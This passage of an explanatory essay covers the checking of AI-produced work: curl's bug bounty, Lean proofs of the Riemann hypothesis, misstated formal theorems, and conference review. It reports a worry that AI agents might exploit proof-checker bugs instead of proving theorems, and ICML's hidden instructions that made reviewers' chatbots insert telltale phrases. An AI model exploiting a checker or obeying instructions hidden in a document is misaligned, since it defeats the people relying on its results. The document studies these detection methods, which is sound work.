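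It is harder to say whether the reviewers would have caught the error by reading more carefully. They would have had to notice a missing step in code that otherwise looked tidy, and every AI reviewer in Litvak's experiment with psychology papers also missed omissions. Before the launch, the test that would have caught the error was one of many the team could have written, though it is easy to name in hindsight.

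Moonwell couldn't reverse the bots' transactions, but it proposed a plan to compensate borrowers. About 181 of them had lost roughly $2.68 million, according to a summary published by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Moonwell would pay them about $310,000 straight away and the rest over 12 months out of future income. The plan needed another vote (The Cryptonomist, 2026).

### When strangers have to do the checking

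The volunteers behind curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, had to check AI output they hadn't asked for. In 2019, curl began paying people who found security flaws in it, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, told The Stack that the bounty had led to about 87 confirmed flaws and cost over $100,000. But it also attracted a growing number of reports that people had generated with AI and apparently hadn't checked.

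Stenberg's figures imply an average payment of about $1,150. If a report takes two minutes to generate and has a one in a hundred chance of being right, someone who submits 100 of them spends a little over three hours and can expect to earn about $1,150. Curl's volunteers have to work through 99 false reports, and they can't skim them, because an overlooked security flaw could affect a huge number of users. The sender could spare them this work by checking the reports first, but that would take more of his own time.

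People noticed this problem quickly, and Stenberg tried several remedies. He added a question about whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Shaming them in public helped somewhat. Finally, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he announced that the payments would stop at the end of January.

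Curl still accepts security reports but no longer pays for them, and it won't help people claim rewards for curl flaws from anyone else. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith. Curl also warned that it would ban and ridicule people who wasted its time. Ending payments gives people less reason to send in many guesses, but it also gives skilled researchers less reason to spend a week looking for a real flaw.

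Curl's problem was people sending unchecked reports, and some AI-assisted reports were valuable. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a collection of posts about the decision, quotes a news report saying that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. In May 2026, he wrote that Anthropic was offering open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation. Maintainers who run a model themselves would still have to check what it finds, but they could choose when to run it and wouldn't have to reply to anyone.

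## Case reports from mathematics and research publishing

Curl's volunteers had to work through every report because no program could identify the correct ones. In mathematics, software called a proof assistant can check a proof, written out in full logical detail, against the basic rules of logic. People can then accept an AI system's proof without reading it.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the square of an odd number is odd. She first defines "odd": n is odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. She then states the theorem and gives a proof. If n = 2k + 1, then

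n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1,

so 2k² + 2k is the whole number that the definition requires. Lean converts this into a long series of tiny steps. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows, by one of a few fixed rules, from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem.

A theorem whose proof passes a proof assistant's kernel is as certain as one from a careful professor, even if an AI system tried ten thousand dead ends before finding the proof. People have to trust the kernel, but they can ignore the author's reputation.

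Until recently, writing formal proofs was too slow for most mathematicians. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

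The kernel can have bugs of its own. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in the number discovered in 2026, because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner hasn't seen one do so unless asked to. The usual precaution is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people. Breitner went further and built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

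### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that every zero of the zeta function (an input for which its value is zero) has a real part of exactly ½, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If true, it puts a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread.

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. It was 17.4 million lines of Lean in about 175,000 files, with no paper to explain them. At ten words a line, a person reading full time at an ordinary speed would need about six years just to read it. Sutherland (2026) recorded that evening, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that one independent checker got through the exported proof in 28 minutes.

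The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same exported file, which several checkers then accepted. The checkers worked on the export because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, and nobody knew what was in 17 million lines from an AI system.

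A 940-page draft of a conventional proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the day of Alpöge's release. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and a leading number theorist had been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that about eight hours after the draft went online, the mathematician who had posted it added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Experts will have to judge whether those problems are real and whether Masullo can repair them.

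Volunteers tried to shorten Alpöge's proof by deleting code that the final theorem didn't use. They could remove only about 8%, and what remained never compiled. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic rewrote it with Claude instead, and within a week of the original release they had a version of 76,000 lines, 99.6% shorter. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the new one takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer. The team also released a version with explanations for human readers, which has about 300,000 lines of code because the shortest proof isn't the easiest to follow.

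In ordinary software, nobody could safely accept a rewrite like this in a week. Reviewers would have to work out whether the 76,000 new lines did everything the old 17.4 million had done, and their tests would cover only some of it. An AI system can cut and rearrange a proof freely because the new version only has to prove the same theorem and pass the kernel's check, however much it differs from the old one.

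### What people still have to read

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check that the statement means what its author intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

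People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author tries to exclude zero but types "less than 0" instead of "greater than 0". No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem applies to no numbers and is trivially true. The kernel would accept a very short proof of it.

For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk was small. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months before the proof, so the statement could not have been written to fit it. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim.

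Other theorems are much harder even to state. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. The example with "less than 0" shows that this kind of evidence can fail.

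Readers also need to check that the formal theorem is the one in the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of 290 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than that, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might easily assume it did.

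A computer-checked proof may establish the same theorem as the written proof but use a different argument. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof released with it. The theorem is still true, but someone who reads the written proof to learn why may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

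### Understanding, importance and credit

Mathematicians usually learn something from a proof that they can use elsewhere, but so far they have learned little from the AI proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled and checked the code, which took him a day and established that the theorem was true. He then began a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, and by the second day it had 265 pages. The draft reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims and proves none of them outright, so after two days he was still far from explaining why the theorem is true (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

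The author's description was also unreliable. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first gave the length of a written version as over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. The kernel that checked the theorem did not check the page count.

The kernel also does not check whether a theorem is important, so it would accept a million useless theorems about sums. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but warn that formalising everything as fast as possible would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

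A checked proof also doesn't record whose idea it was. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Nobody seems to disagree with that account. The Navier–Stokes result, however, led to a bitter dispute, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of his team's progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from what he had typed into its coding tool. Gusev and Bernal Neira decided they couldn't settle who did what.

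### Limits on papers and tests of understanding

The MIT mathematician Etingof (2026) advises students to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI. A conference can't count on every author to do this, so the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field.

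Each author may appear on at most five submissions. Papers are public and carry their authors' names, partly to make authors stand behind their work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. An author must record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the paper. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

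The organisers received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. STOC lists 1,665. The count doesn't show how many of the extra papers AI helped to write, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the limits. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which total about 700 hours, or about seven hours per committee member if divided equally among all 99.

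Judging a talk takes less work than reading a proof closely, and an author who doesn't understand the paper will probably struggle to explain its main idea for 20 minutes. But a talk may also measure things other than understanding. The theorist Lance Fortnow worries in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the talk will hurt people who aren't native English speakers, and that the limit of five papers may hurt students whose adviser is very productive. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether the rules work.

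In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), Fortnow also reported that a group of theory faculty want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Generating 30 papers in a year would then help a candidate only by giving them more to choose from, and a committee could read the three chosen papers properly. The limit would disadvantage a candidate who had five good ideas.

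### The next generation of checkers

People who use proof assistants must still judge definitions and explain results, and both tasks take years of training. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT asked 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions how AI was affecting them. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports the survey's main results.

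| | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | about 70% | 9% |
| Motivation to do research | 77% | 10% |
| Prospects of a tenured job | 76% | 7% |

DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that more than half of respondents in a survey of MIT's mathematics department disliked using AI for research. Many still paid for it, including about 17% who spent $200 a month of their own money on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, mostly for fear of falling behind.

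The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and then spread, so unhappy people may have been more likely to respond. It asked whether the chance of staying had changed, so a fall from 90% to 85% counts the same as a decision to quit. On the other hand, everyone replied before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved, and almost everyone replied before OpenAI's October release. If many do leave, fewer people will be able to tell whether the next 5,600 lines of definitions are right.

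### Fields without a checker

Most research can't be checked by software in the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a formal proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of AI agents a short description of a topic in optimisation theory or physical science and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced more than the two researchers could review in months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They point out that journals assume an author has examined a paper before a reviewer sees it, and here that first examination was missing.

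Submissions are growing quickly elsewhere too. STOC's organisers report that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, received 60,000 papers for 2027, up from 20,000 for 2026 and 12,000 for 2025. At four reviews per paper, the 2027 submissions require 240,000 reviews. Some of the growth would have happened without AI.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), tried to isolate AI's contribution. They identified which words become more common when a language model rewrites an abstract, then looked for that pattern in about two million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024. Researchers whose abstracts showed it posted about a third more papers on arXiv, and over 50% more on two other preprint sites, than similar researchers whose abstracts didn't, though people may start using AI because they have a lot to write up. The study also found that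 more complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI but a worse chance among papers with them, so reviewers had lost a useful clue.

Reviewers use AI as well. In November 2025, Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated. Its software is a classifier trained on examples of human and AI writing, so it can't distinguish a reviewer who never opened the paper from one who read it closely and had a chatbot write up her notes.

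The organisers of ICML, another machine-learning conference, instead hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers, so that a chatbot given the file would put particular phrases in its review. In March 2026 they reported finding these phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. They rejected 497 papers that those people had submitted. This method produces very few false accusations, but it misses anyone who notices the instructions or pastes in only part of the text.

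Invented references are the easiest of these problems to prove. In January 2026, the detection company GPTZero reported at least 100 in 51 of the 4,841 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers it had scanned. Its software flagged references that it couldn't match to anything online, and people then confirmed that the works didn't exist. Only about 1% of the scanned papers were affected, and their results may still be sound. But anyone can check a reference by searching for its title, and several reviewers had passed each of these papers. Errors that take hours to find probably get through review more often, as they did in the tests with planted errors.

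### Work that has to be graded by hand

Research also has qualities that no search or test can measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and had people grade the results against what it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met that standard on any task. The graders gave Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of automatically scored tests.

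On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. A report can have all these faults even if every sentence in it is true. AI graders might not have helped, because the models preferred their own output to better human work. The grades depend on one organisation's taste, and another might have graded more leniently. However, two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

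### How far the mathematical case extends

Formal proof can cover parts of many other jobs. An AI system could prove that no visitor can like a page more than once, because that is a precise statement about a program, but nobody can formally state that visitors will enjoy the page. Moonwell's faulty price calculation falls between these two cases. A proof that the code matched its specification would have prevented the loss only if the specification included multiplying by the price of ether, and the people who overlooked that step in the code might have left it out of the specification too.

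The Riemann hypothesis was unusually suited to this kind of checking because mathematicians had agreed for 167 years on what they wanted to prove. Most people discover what they want by looking at drafts. A comment on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) suggests that quick proofs can help with this too. If a company can get a new proof overnight, it can try a version of a security policy, see what it allows, and correct it the next day. Its staff would still have to recognise that the policy allowed something they didn't want.
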